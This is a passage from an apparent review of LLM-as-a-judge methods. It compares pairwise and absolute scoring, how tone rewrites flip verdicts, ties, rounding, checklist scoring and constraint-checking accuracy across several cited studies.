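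| Judge | Assertive, absolute | Assertive, pairwise | Wordy, absolute | Wordy, pairwise | Flattering, absolute | Flattering, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.5 | 33.3 | 8.0 | 31.0 | 10.5 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.0 | 42.5 | 12.0 | 39.0 | 7.5 | 32.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 11.0 | 41.0 | 9.0 | 35.5 | 10.5 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.5 | 25.5 | 8.0 | 35.2 | 10.2 | 36.0 |
| Average | 9.0 | 35.5 | 9.3 | 35.2 | 9.7 | 34.9 |

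Pairwise verdicts flipped about 35% of the time, compared with about 9% for absolute scores. This gap appeared for every judge and every distractor. Using a larger model did not reliably reduce flips, since Llama-3.3-70B had the highest flip rate for assertiveness and Qwen2.5-72B had the lowest.

A flip is not necessarily a mistake, because the first verdict may have been wrong, and some readers would prefer a more polite answer to an open-ended question. Tripathi and colleagues stress that this test measures how far a judge departs from its earlier verdicts, not how accurate the judge is.

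### The leaderboard experiment

If tone flips verdicts, a developer could use it to push a model up a leaderboard. Tripathi and colleagues tried this with the six models whose answers come with MT-bench: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. They ranked them by Elo rating, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into one number per player. A model rated d points above another should win a share of their comparisons equal to

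1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time.

The researchers calculated one set of ratings from pairwise verdicts and another from absolute scores, which they converted into wins and losses. They then had the answers of the three lowest-rated models (GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B) rewritten to sound assertive, and calculated the ratings again. The three models' ratings rose considerably with pairwise verdicts and changed less with absolute scores.

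The second result is hard to trust because the ranking it starts from is questionable. Under absolute scoring, the paper lists the low-ranked models as GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4. That would put GPT-4, the strongest of the six, below Alpaca-13B and Vicuna-13B, two small open models. "GPT-4" may be a misprint, since the paper also calls the rewriting model "GPT-3.5 Mini", a name OpenAI has never used for a model and which may refer to o3-mini. But if GPT-4 really did rank that low, absolute scoring ranked the models badly before anyone changed the tone, and the stability of that ranking is no advantage.

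It would also mean that the two tests used rewrites of different models' answers. An assertive rewrite might help GPT-4's answers less than Alpaca-13B's, since GPT-4 already wrote well.

Ties could also make the absolute ratings more stable. Suppose a weak model wins 20% of its comparisons against an average opponent, and an assertive tone raises this to 40%. Without ties, its rating relative to that opponent rises about 170 points, from −241 to −70. Suppose instead that 60% of comparisons are ties, each counted as half a win, and that tone raises the model's win rate in the rest from 20% to 40%. Its rating then rises only 57 points, from −85 to −28, even though tone sways the judge just as much when it picks a winner. Tripathi and colleagues don't explain how they converted equal scores into comparison results.

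### Why a direct comparison might favor style

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the proposed explanation with a job interview. An interviewer must choose between Alice and Bob for a research engineering post. Bob has the stronger technical skills, but Alice speaks more fluently, and fluency is easy to notice when the two are compared. If the interviewer saw each candidate alone, he or she would measure that candidate against the job. The paper cites psychological studies from the 1970s in which people simplified complex choices by attending to only part of the information.

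On this account, a judge may understand both responses and still choose badly. Jeong and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the worse output usually looks more polished. They had a judge, apparently GPT-3.5 Turbo, list the strengths and weaknesses of both outputs before choosing, which raised its accuracy only from 36% to 40%. Two of the researchers read its explanations for a random 100 of the pairs it still got wrong. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described the flaws of the worse output.

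This suggests that the judge often noticed a flaw and then gave it too little weight. But a judge that has to list weaknesses will nearly always find some, and the researchers don't report how often it also criticized the better output. They were also checking their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that focusing on the worse output's flaws may have made the count less reliable.

The published example is not very persuasive either. The task was to write a witty headline summarizing an article about spinach increasing intelligence. People preferred "Spinach: The New Brain Food, or Just Another Leafy Green?" The judge preferred "Spinach It To Win: Eating Spinach Can Boost Your Brain Power!", after describing "win" as slightly exaggerated and the tone as perhaps too informal. Neither criticism shows that the judge's choice broke the instruction, and that headline arguably summarizes the article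 better.

This failure also occurs when judges score answers one at a time. In the study by Doddapaneni and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo did this and sometimes reported a mistake without lowering the score. To show that the rival response causes the failure in pairwise comparison, researchers need to change only whether the judge can see that response.

Jeong and colleagues came close to doing this. In the first version of their test, the judge assessed each output in turn with both in view. In the second, it wrote an assessment of each output without seeing the other, then compared the two outputs using those assessments. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose correctly 38% of the time in the first version and 54% in the second. Four of the other five judges also improved, while GPT-4o scored 86% in both. This is better evidence than the 64 explanations, because both versions require the same kind of reasoning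 and end with a direct comparison.

An LLM judge's reasoning can change when it sees two outputs together instead of one alone. In one pair, the instruction asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One output describes a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other lists applications in medicine, finance and elsewhere. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two outputs and explained its choice, it cited the list's breadth as a strength and the vacuum cleaner's lack of variety as a weakness. When it assessed the list alone, it faulted the list because the instruction had asked for a single example.

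Tripathi and colleagues found other signs that a verdict depends on what else the judge is shown. They gave two Llama 3 models three responses to rank and then replaced one of them. The order of the other two should not have changed, but it reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, depending on the model and on where the replaced response stood. In pairwise comparisons, the 8-billion-parameter model preferred A to B and B to C without preferring A to C in 10.8% of cases, and the 70-billion-parameter model did so in 7.6%. Separate scores can't produce this pattern, because numbers always fall in a consistent order. Random errors could account for some of these cases, so the results are consistent with the explanation but don't confirm it.

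### What a coarse scale can hide

A judge that scores in whole points can be sensitive to tone without reversing its ranking of two responses. Suppose two responses deserve 5.6 and 5.4, and the judge rounds these to 6 and 5. Rewriting the second in an assertive tone raises its unrounded score to 5.8, which is higher than the first, but both now round to 6 and the result is a tie.

When a judge scores responses in whole points, a tone effect smaller than one point cannot reverse their ranking. The lower-scored response starts at least one point behind, and the effect can raise its rounded score by at most one point, so it can tie with the other response but not overtake it. A low flip rate on such a scale may therefore show that tone has no effect, or only that its effect is smaller than one point.

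The same scoring steps can hide real differences in quality. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses, both by scoring each response from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 59.8% of the pairs, but it declared a tie in only 3.9% of the direct comparisons.

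In 3,662 pairs, the two responses received equal scores although the reference labels favored one. When GPT-5 compared these responses directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% for the smallest differences to 94.1% for the largest. The reference labels are imperfect, and 7% of the 7,000 pairs contained a deliberately bad response. Even so, GPT-5 could evidently tell many of these responses apart even though it had scored them equally. Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that when printed scores tied, the underlying probabilities usually favored the right response.

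When a pairwise judge picks a winner instead of declaring a tie, the difference between the responses may or may not be real. The responses in IFEval-TweakSet were meant to be equal, so most of the differences the judge found there were not real. We can't tell whether this is also true of MT-bench, because nobody knows which of its pairs were equal.

Ties also make the 9% flip rate on MT-bench hard to interpret. If two answers have the same score, neither is ranked lower, so it is unclear which one to rewrite. Tripathi and colleagues don't say how they handled such pairs. If they counted them as not flipped, the rate among pairs with a winner must be higher than 9%. With as many ties as Landesberg found, it would be about 22%, which would account for about half of the gap between 9% and the pairwise rate of 35%. Ties could account for the whole gap only if about 74% of the pairs were tied,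 an unusually high share.

### Rewriting without changing the tone

Some of the flips may have nothing to do with assertiveness, wordiness or flattery. The three rewrites are very different, yet their average pairwise flip rates all fall between 34.9% and 35.5%. That could be a coincidence, or much of the effect could come from something the rewrites share. All of them replaced a 2023 model's wording with o3-mini's, which may have been better.

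Random variation may also explain some of the reversals. Only the losing answer was rewritten, so if chance changed a close verdict, the change could only favor the rewritten answer. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how much verdicts vary when the responses stay the same. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared 29 pairs of good responses 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The judges' scores for the two responses were typically less than half a point apart on a ten-point scale.

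That figure can't serve as a baseline to subtract from 35%, because Yagubyan chose closely matched pairs and let the judges sample their answers at random. Tripathi and colleagues used the models' probabilities and combined both response orders, which removes most of this variation. But the figure shows how many pairwise verdicts are close calls, which a small change in wording could reverse as easily as a change in tone.

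A neutral paraphrase would separate the effect of tone from the effect of rewording. The researchers would have o3-mini reword the losing answer in the same tone, then count how many verdicts flipped. If neutral rewording flipped 25% of pairwise verdicts and assertive rewording flipped 35%, tone would account for only 10 percentage points. Tripathi and colleagues report no such control, though it is standard elsewhere. For example, the tests by Dev and colleagues include paraphrases that should leave a judge's score unchanged.

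In a different task, neutral rewording barely changed judges' accuracy. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) had judges find the step at which a recorded chain of reasoning went wrong. When DeepSeek V4 Pro paraphrased the faulty step, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 5's by 0.4, both within the margin of error. This is only mildly reassuring, because accuracy can stay level while individual verdicts change in both directions. The judges were also looking for an error, not choosing between two similar responses, where small changes matter more.

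### What the severity test adds

The severity test counts a tie as an error, so a judge that gave every response a 7 would have an accuracy of zero. When the violating response was assertive, pairwise accuracy fell, but absolute scoring stayed about as accurate as before. The two larger judges must therefore have detected at least some of the violations when they scored responses alone.

Rounding can't easily explain this result. A tone effect of 0.3 points would push about 30% of violating responses up to the next whole score. Those that had been one point behind would then tie, and accuracy would fall. Stable accuracy means that tone added very little, or that most violating responses were already two or more points behind. It could also mean that the judges penalized the tone.

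If the violating responses were much worse, the test may have been too easy to reveal a loss of sensitivity. Zhao and colleagues show how this can happen in pairwise comparison. They tried to remove the preference for citations with five increasingly strict prompts. They also built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion, but a step in the argument was missing or weaker in the answer with citations. Two annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 of them.

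GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer every time with the plainest prompt. With the strictest, it did so only 2% of the time and declared a tie in almost all the other cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declared ties in 28.5% of its comparisons even with a less extreme prompt, which told judges to put correctness first. The commercial judges were still at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong. They had stopped rewarding citations, but they had also lost much of their ability to recognize a moderately better answer.

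IFEval-TweakSet's deliberate violations of simple rules may be closer to the obvious errors, which makes Severity-1, the mildest level, the most informative one.

Tripathi and colleagues don't say how they treated ties, which also affects how far the severity results and the tie rates can be combined. They describe their absolute scores as averages weighted by probability, which almost never coincide exactly, but they report identical scores for 85% to 93% of equally compliant pairs. They probably rounded the averages or used the most likely score, at least for that test, but the paper doesn't say whether the same rule applied to the severity test.

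Suppose a judge gives 6.3 to a compliant response, 6.1 to an equally compliant but assertive one, and 5.6 to one that breaks the instructions. Rounding gives all three a 6, so the judge correctly ties the first two but misses the violation. Without rounding, it ranks the violating response last but wrongly prefers the first response to the second. If the researchers rounded in one test and not in the other, absolute scoring would appear to both declare ties and catch violations, although neither rounded nor unrounded scores do both in this example.

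If they rounded scores in both tests, the evidence for absolute scoring is stronger, because the same whole-number scores would have kept equally compliant responses tied and placed violating ones at least a point lower. If they did not round scores in the severity test, we could infer little from the high tie rates about how the judges performed there. The stable accuracy would still support absolute scoring, because rounding could not have hidden the effect of tone.

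## When is pairwise comparison the more accurate format?

Pairwise comparison is usually more accurate on ordinary responses, because it detects differences in quality that separate scores miss. Absolute scoring is more accurate on pairs designed so that the worse response looks better, although the advantage is small for strong judges. Absolute scoring also takes less compute when there are many responses to rank.

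### Ordinary and adversarial pairs

Jeong and colleagues tested both formats on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, on MT-Bench, and on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2. The table shows the accuracy of the four OpenAI judges:

| Judge | LLMBar adversarial, absolute | LLMBar adversarial, pairwise | MT-Bench, absolute | MT-Bench, pairwise | RewardBench chat, absolute | RewardBench chat, pairwise |
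|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

Absolute scoring was more accurate than pairwise comparison on the adversarial pairs with every judge, but its lead was 16 percentage points with GPT-3.5 Turbo and only 2 with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o lead amounts to six of the 319 pairs, which could easily be chance.

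LLMBar's filter removed pairs that ChatGPT usually judged correctly in pairwise comparison, which may have exaggerated absolute scoring's lead for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A different format would probably do better on the remaining pairs even if it were no better in general. The filter is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because Prometheus-v2-7B, an open model trained as a judge, was not used in the filtering and also did better with absolute scoring (48.9% against 39.2% with pairwise comparison).

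Nearly all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's gain from pairwise comparison came from pairs in which the violating output answers a different instruction. On the 47 GPTOut pairs, where the violating output is an unhelpful answer to the right instruction, the model judged one more pair correctly with pairwise comparison than with absolute scoring. The adversarial result may therefore be weak evidence about responses that answer the right question but break a formatting rule.

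Ties put absolute scoring at a disadvantage on MT-Bench, where Jeong and colleagues used the printed scores. Two responses with the same score counted as a tie even when people preferred one of them. This may be why GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o-mini with absolute scoring. The RewardBench pairs make a fairer test, because their labels have no ties and the researchers used probability-weighted scores. With all four judges, pairwise comparison still made 37% to 63% fewer errors than absolute scoring, so ties can't account for its whole advantage.

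Open models show a similar split. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 of them on five sets of human-labeled response pairs in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. Absolute scoring was more accurate than pairwise comparison only on LLMBar's adversarial set, by 65.0% to 61.7%. A different pairwise prompt, which stressed following the instruction, being factually correct and avoiding verbosity, reached 67.8% on the same pairs, so changing the prompt made more difference there than changing the format.

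### Why the better format changes

The noise model from earlier sections can explain why each format wins on different pairs. Let d be the real difference in quality between two responses, and b the bonus that the worse one earns for its style in pairwise comparison. Suppose style has no effect on absolute scores, but that these are noisier because the judge scores each response without the other for reference. If the noise has a standard deviation of σₚ in pairwise comparison and σₐ in absolute scoring, the accuracies are

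pairwise: Φ((d − b) / σₚ)

absolute: Φ(d / σₐ).

Pairwise comparison is then more accurate whenever

b < d(1 − σₚ/σₐ).

With invented values of 1 for σₚ and 1.5 for σₐ, pairwise comparison is more accurate as long as the style bonus is less than a third of the real difference. If one broken constraint makes a difference of 0.8 and there is no style bonus, pairwise accuracy is 79% and absolute accuracy is 70%. A style bonus of 0.6 lowers pairwise accuracy to 58% but leaves absolute accuracy at 70%.

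On this account, adversarial pairs favor absolute scoring because the worse response nearly always has the style bonus. In ordinary pairs the better response often has it, which makes pairwise comparison even more accurate. For a strong judge, the difference in quality is larger relative to the style bonus, so its accuracy falls less on adversarial pairs.

### Instructions with several constraints

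IF-RewardBench is closer to everyday instruction following than either LLMBar or MT-Bench. Wen and colleagues report that scoring each response against a checklist of constraints outperformed pairwise comparison without one. The result is less clear for single requests, which have no system prompt or earlier conversation. These are the Kendall's tau values for three judges:

| Judge | All instructions, checklist | All instructions, pairwise | Single requests, checklist | Single requests, pairwise |
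|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 | 0.513 | 0.561 | 0.589 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.429 | 0.359 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 | 0.288 | 0.359 | 0.397 |

On single requests, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 did slightly better with pairwise comparison, even without a checklist. Much of the checklist's overall advantage for these two judges probably comes from the conflicts between system prompts and users described earlier, where pairwise judges often gave priority to the wrong one. The test also changed both the format and the use of a checklist, so it can't isolate the effect of the format.

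### Detailed rubrics and clustered scores

Pairwise comparison can be more accurate even when judges have a detailed rubric, which should help absolute scoring most because it defines each score. *MENLO* (2025), a study of how native-sounding responses are in 47 languages, gave judges such rubrics and found that pairwise comparison predicted people's preferences better than absolute scoring, by up to 18 percentage points. Absolute scoring remained 15 points behind on average when its prompt also included graded examples.

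A stronger judge can be worse at absolute scoring. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), two judges, Flash and the weaker Flash-Lite, evaluated descriptions of a simulated lander's flights. Flash was 1.4 points more accurate than Flash-Lite when comparing descriptions but 1.8 points less accurate when scoring them. Its scores clustered at the extremes. It gave 274 descriptions a 0 and 731 a 9, so half of the pairs tied. Comparison was more accurate than scoring for both judges, even though the researchers counted ties as half correct.

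Pairwise comparison has also been more accurate in tasks other than ranking responses. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* cites a 2024 study in which ChatGPT estimated the difficulty of 658 reading questions. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the true difficulty when it compared questions in pairs, and 0.18 when it rated them one at a time.

### The effect of the judge model

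The best way to prompt a judge depends on the model. In *REIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested 25 open models with 15 evaluation methods on four sets of pairs. All the methods end in a pairwise verdict, so the study doesn't test absolute scoring. But in one of them, the hybrid by Jeong and colleagues, the judge assesses each response alone before comparing them.

This hybrid had the highest average accuracy across the models, 67.9% against 66.2% for a plain comparison. It helped weaker models most, and ranked only seventh when Liu and colleagues compared each method's best result with any model. Its effect also depended on the material. It raised average accuracy from 53.5% to 61.8% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, but lowered it from 66.0% to 63.8% on summaries written to a user's requirements.

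Accuracy depended far more on the model than on the method. Average accuracy ranged from 61% to 68% across the 15 methods, and from 50% to 84% across the 25 models. A developer who can afford a better judge will probably gain more from it than from changing the prompt.

### Choosing the best of several good responses

Developers often generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one that a judge scores highest. Landesberg tested this on 5,000 chatbot prompts with four responses each, which GPT-5 scored from 0 to 100. The main measure was recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

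recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best response − quality of a random choice).

In one of Landesberg's examples, the four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, so a random choice averages about 0.74. Recovery is 100% for a judge that always finds the best response, and zero for one that gives all four the same score and so has to choose at random.

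GPT-5's recovery was 21%. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Much of the overall correlation came from some prompts having better responses than others. In a sample of 500 prompts, 99% had at least two responses tied for the top score.

When GPT-5 chose between two responses, comparing them directly raised recovery from 21% to 61%. But the advantage disappeared in a stricter test, where the judge compared every pair among four responses:

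| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, absolute | Recovery, pairwise | Tokens, absolute | Tokens, pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 199,087 | 478,549 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 180,389 | 370,950 |

Pairwise comparison used more than twice as many tokens and chose worse responses. However, the samples are small, and GPT-5's absolute scores recovered 80% in this test but only 21% in the main test, so the two tests must differ in something besides the format. Another analysis favored pairwise comparison among four responses, where it recovered 51% and absolute scoring recovered 21%. That analysis covered 3,741 prompts, but almost none had verdicts for all six pairs. The evidence for pairwise comparison is therefore much stronger for choosing between two responses than among four.

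Absolute scoring does not always produce low recovery. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, GPT-5.2 recovered 69% and Claude Sonnet 4 recovered 48%. Asking for several scores also helps a little. When Landesberg averaged five scores per response, ties for first place fell from 99% to 29% of prompts, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Breaking a tie evidently didn't usually put the best response first.

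### Unstable winners between nearly equal responses

Pairwise comparison can also give a clear verdict when the difference between two responses is negligible. When Yagubyan had two judges compare each pair of good responses 50 times, most of the instability came from a minority of pairs. For each judge, 8 of the 29 pairs had more than 20% of verdicts against the majority.

Repeating the comparison and taking a majority vote makes the verdict more stable. A single verdict matched the majority of all 50 verdicts about 87% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 votes. For the 15 least stable pairs, 15 votes reached only 90%. Turning off random sampling reduced the share of minority verdicts to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

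A stable verdict can still depend on arbitrary choices in the prompt's wording. When Yagubyan reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 tests. Majority voting doesn't correct this, because all the votes use the same prompt.

Absolute scores were no more dependable on these pairs. Repeated scores for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, while the average gap between two responses was 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini. The difference between two single scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85 (0.6 × √2). Even with a gap of 0.36, scoring each response once would give the right order only about 66% of the time (Φ(0.36/0.85) ≈ 0.66). Averaging about 15 scores for each response would raise this to 95%.

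The importance of an unstable winner depends on how the verdict is used. If a developer only wants to keep one of two nearly equal responses, picking the wrong one does almost no harm. But if the verdict becomes a training label, the model may be learning from noise, and a tie would be the better label.

### Scores on different scales

Absolute scoring requires a choice of scale, and the choice can change the result. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six language models and 12 graduate students score the same 150 items from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Scorers could use fractions on every scale, so the shorter scales were not necessarily coarser.

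The intraclass correlation measures agreement between two sets of scores. It is 1 when they are identical and falls when one set is consistently higher or ranks the items differently. By this measure, agreement between the models' average scores and the students' was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.840 on 0–100 and 0.805 on 0–10. On MT-Bench, 0–10 had the highest agreement, at 0.570, but the figures for individual benchmarks each come from only 25 items.

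The choice of scoring scale mattered most on open-ended tasks. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range and checked whether they agreed across the three scales. Average agreement was above 0.9 for judging how similar two sentences are, but 0.74 on MT-Bench, where Mistral-7B's agreement was only 0.48. So a 4 out of 5 in one study may not be equivalent to an 80 out of 100 in another, even with the same judge.

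Agreement with human scores is only indirect evidence of ranking accuracy. A judge that scores every response half a point too high agrees less with people but still ranks the responses in the same order. The scoring scale affects ranking only if it changes that order or produces more ties.

### The cost of ranking many responses

Comparing every pair of n responses in both orders takes n − 1 times as many prompts as absolute scoring, and each prompt is longer because it contains two responses.

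Comparing every pair of responses can add hundreds of thousands of judgments in training. Shi and colleagues generated five responses to each of 60,000 instructions and compared every pair, which required 600,000 judgments. Absolute scoring would have required 300,000, and comparing every pair in both orders would have required 1.2 million.

Finding the best of eight responses takes 28 comparisons if the judge compares every pair, but only seven in a knockout tournament. For a full ranking, *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* recommends comparing only some of the pairs and estimating each item's strength with the Bradley-Terry model.

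These shortcuts work less well when a judge's preferences are inconsistent. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. In a knockout, whichever response sits out the first comparison wins. For example, if A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. Comparing all three pairs doesn't help, because each response wins once.

The inconsistent preferences that Tripathi and colleagues measured were slightly less common for instruction following (8.5% for Llama-3-8B and 6.0% for Llama-3-70B) than overall. Showing the judge three responses at once takes fewer prompts, but its ranking of two of them can then depend on the third. This happened in 6% to 15% of instruction-following cases.

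Absolute scoring avoids both problems, and adding one more response takes only one more prompt. But the new score is comparable with the old ones only if the judge, prompt and scale are all unchanged. If the provider updates the judge, a developer may have to score every response again.

### Which format to use

Tripathi and colleagues recommend absolute scoring for instruction following and correctness, and they advise against pairwise comparison when responses are close in quality. Landesberg's results for two responses suggest the opposite, since GPT-5 often found real differences when it compared responses that it had scored equally. A judge is more likely to report a difference in pairwise comparison than in absolute scoring, whether or not the difference is real.

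Absolute scoring is safer when the worse response may be the more polished one, especially if the judge is weak. This can happen on a public leaderboard, where developers have a reason to tune a model's style to the judge. Absolute scoring also suits large sets of responses, as long as the judge doesn't give most of them the same score. A developer can check for this by counting ties in a small sample, and can use probability-weighted scores if ties are common.

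Pairwise comparison is the better choice for two ordinary responses that differ slightly in quality, particularly when the judge's scores are coarse and its token probabilities are unavailable. The judge needs to see the pair in both orders and be able to declare a tie. In tests by Jeong and colleagues, strong judges had similar accuracy with either format on adversarial pairs, so cost may matter more in that case.

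## What makes judges better at catching violations?

Code is the most reliable way to check any constraint it can verify. For other constraints, judges catch more violations when they have a list of the constraints, check them one at a time and reason before answering. Repeated votes from one judge and panels of several judges help less than the number of extra judgments suggests, because judges tend to repeat their own mistakes and each other's. None of the studies of these methods tested them on violating responses rewritten to sound assertive.

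### Leaving the counting to code

A program that counts words gives the same answer every time, and tone doesn't affect it. LLM judges are poor at counting, even when their verdicts are consistent. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) had four judges check AI-written performance reviews and career statements 90 times each, with random sampling turned off. The judges repeated their verdicts more than 99% of the time. But when they justified a verdict on a word limit, they gave their most common word count in only 19% of runs for the reviews and 30% for the career statements.

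A judge might count 185 words in a review in one run and 192 in the next. At least one count is wrong, but both are under the 200-word limit, so the verdict stays the same. If the review actually had 205 words, the judge would wrongly pass it both times. The study measured judges' consistency, not their accuracy, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Shergadwala recommends using code to check word limits, JSON and exact phrases, and using judges only for tone and meaning.

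A program can't reliably check some constraints that sound mechanical. Wen and colleagues give the example of ten titles with no more than eight words each. Counting the words is easy, but the program first has to find the titles, which may be numbered, bulleted or mixed with comments. Another example is a requirement to bold every adjective that expresses a feeling. Code can detect bold text, but it can't reliably tell which adjectives express feelings. A judge could extract the titles and leave the counting to code, though the code wouldn't check any title the judge missed.

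### Better instructions for the judge

Zeng and colleagues tried several prompts with GPT-4 in 2023. The simplest change added general rules, such as giving priority to whether the output honestly carries out the instruction. Other prompts kept the rules and had GPT-4 first write its own criteria for a good answer, or its own answer to use as a reference. The table shows accuracy on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, with separate columns for outputs that answer a different instruction (Neighbor) and unhelpful answers to the right one (GPTOut):

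| Prompt | Adversarial mean | Neighbor | GPTOut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 73.1% | 64.2% | 76.6% |
| Rules | 80.8% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Rules and a short explanation first | 76.6% | 75.0% | 74.5% |
| Rules and a discussion between several judges | 78.9% | 82.5% | 68.1% |
| Rules and GPT-4's own criteria | 82.0% | 83.2% | 73.4% |
| Rules and GPT-4's own reference answer | 82.6% | 80.6% | 77.7% |
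| Rules, criteria and reference answer | 82.8% | 85.4% | 72.3% |

The rules account for almost eight of the ten points gained and need no extra prompts. The full combination raised accuracy by 21 points on Neighbor pairs but lowered it by 4 on GPTOut, or two of the 47 pairs. This makes sense if the rules and criteria mainly remind the judge what the user asked for, since a reminder would help more with outputs that answer the wrong question than with bad answers to the right one.

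Another prompt included GPT-4's own reasoning from both orders of the two responses and an instruction to resolve any contradiction. GPT-4 then gave the same verdict in both orders for 97% of pairs, up from 91% with the rules alone, but its accuracy stayed at about 80%.

### Assessing each response before comparing them

PRePair, the hybrid method by Jeong and colleagues, was more accurate than plain pairwise comparison on LLMBar's adversarial pairs. The gain was 18 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 10 for GPT-4o-mini, 3 for GPT-4 and 0.3 for GPT-4o, which is one pair out of 319. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain is either 9 or 22 points, because the paper gives two different baselines.

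For the four OpenAI judges, PRePair's accuracy on these pairs was within two points of absolute scoring, a simpler method. But PRePair also keeps most of the benefit of direct comparison on ordinary pairs. On MT-Bench, it was about 3 points less accurate than direct comparison for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, and hardly different for the other two. All four judges were still more accurate with PRePair than with absolute scoring.

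The method needs one extra prompt per response, but a developer can reuse each assessment across comparisons. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes eight assessments and 28 comparisons, or 56 comparisons if the judge sees each pair in both orders.

### Checklist scoring

Wen and colleagues had 12 general-purpose models rank responses on IF-RewardBench in two ways: with a checklist, and by comparing pairs without one. All 12 ranked responses better with the checklist, which raised tau by 0.06 for Gemini-3-Flash and by 0.15 for GLM-4.6.

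The gain may come from the list itself, which tells the judge what to look for, and not from scoring responses separately. Its size varied with the type of instruction. For the nine judges with separate figures, the average gains were:

| Instruction type | Average gain in tau | Smallest and largest gain | Approximate gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 0.04 | −0.04 to 0.10 | 2 points |
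| Conversation | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.17 | 6 points |
| System prompt | 0.24 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 12 points |

The checklist helped most where the constraints are hard to find or rank. In a conversation, some constraints may be several messages back. When the system prompt and the user disagree, a list of the constraints that apply should settle which one to follow. The checklist added little for single requests, where all the constraints are in one message. The number of constraints can't explain the difference, since single requests have more on average (5.5) than conversations (4.5).

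Wen and colleagues did not give the same checklist to a judge that compares two responses, so their results don't isolate the effect of the format. They also used unusually good checklists, which language models drafted and people corrected. If an automatically written checklist omits a constraint, the judge probably won't check for it.

Checklist scores also tie often. Suppose a judge catches 60% of violations and wrongly reports 5% of met constraints as broken, and its errors are independent. When it compares a response that meets all five constraints with one that breaks a single constraint, it ranks the compliant response higher in about 55% of pairs, ties the two in 37%, and ranks the violating response higher in just under 9%.

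The checklist lost its advantage when judges had to choose the best of eight responses. Eight of the 12 judges chose slightly better responses by comparing them in pairs. With GPT-5-mini, for example, the chosen responses met 85.7% of their constraints after pairwise comparison and 83.8% after checklist scoring. Ties may explain the change, because when several responses shared the top score, Wen and colleagues used their average quality, and the judge could get no credit for picking the best of them.

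### How reliable is a verdict on one constraint?

A checklist score depends on the judge's verdict on each constraint. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested these verdicts on 3,486 constraints from existing benchmarks, using ordinary model responses. Four judges first checked each response against its whole checklist, and the researchers dropped every constraint on which all four agreed. The judges then checked the remaining constraints one at a time, and those on which they now agreed became the easy set. For the rest, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' arguments and decided. The constraints on which these two models agreed became the hard set, and the researchers discarded the others.

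The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met constraints and its accuracy on broken ones. A judge that guesses or calls every constraint met scores 50%.

| Judge | Easy set | Hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | not tested | 83.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | not tested | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% |
| o3-mini | 87.2% | 70.2% |
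| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% |

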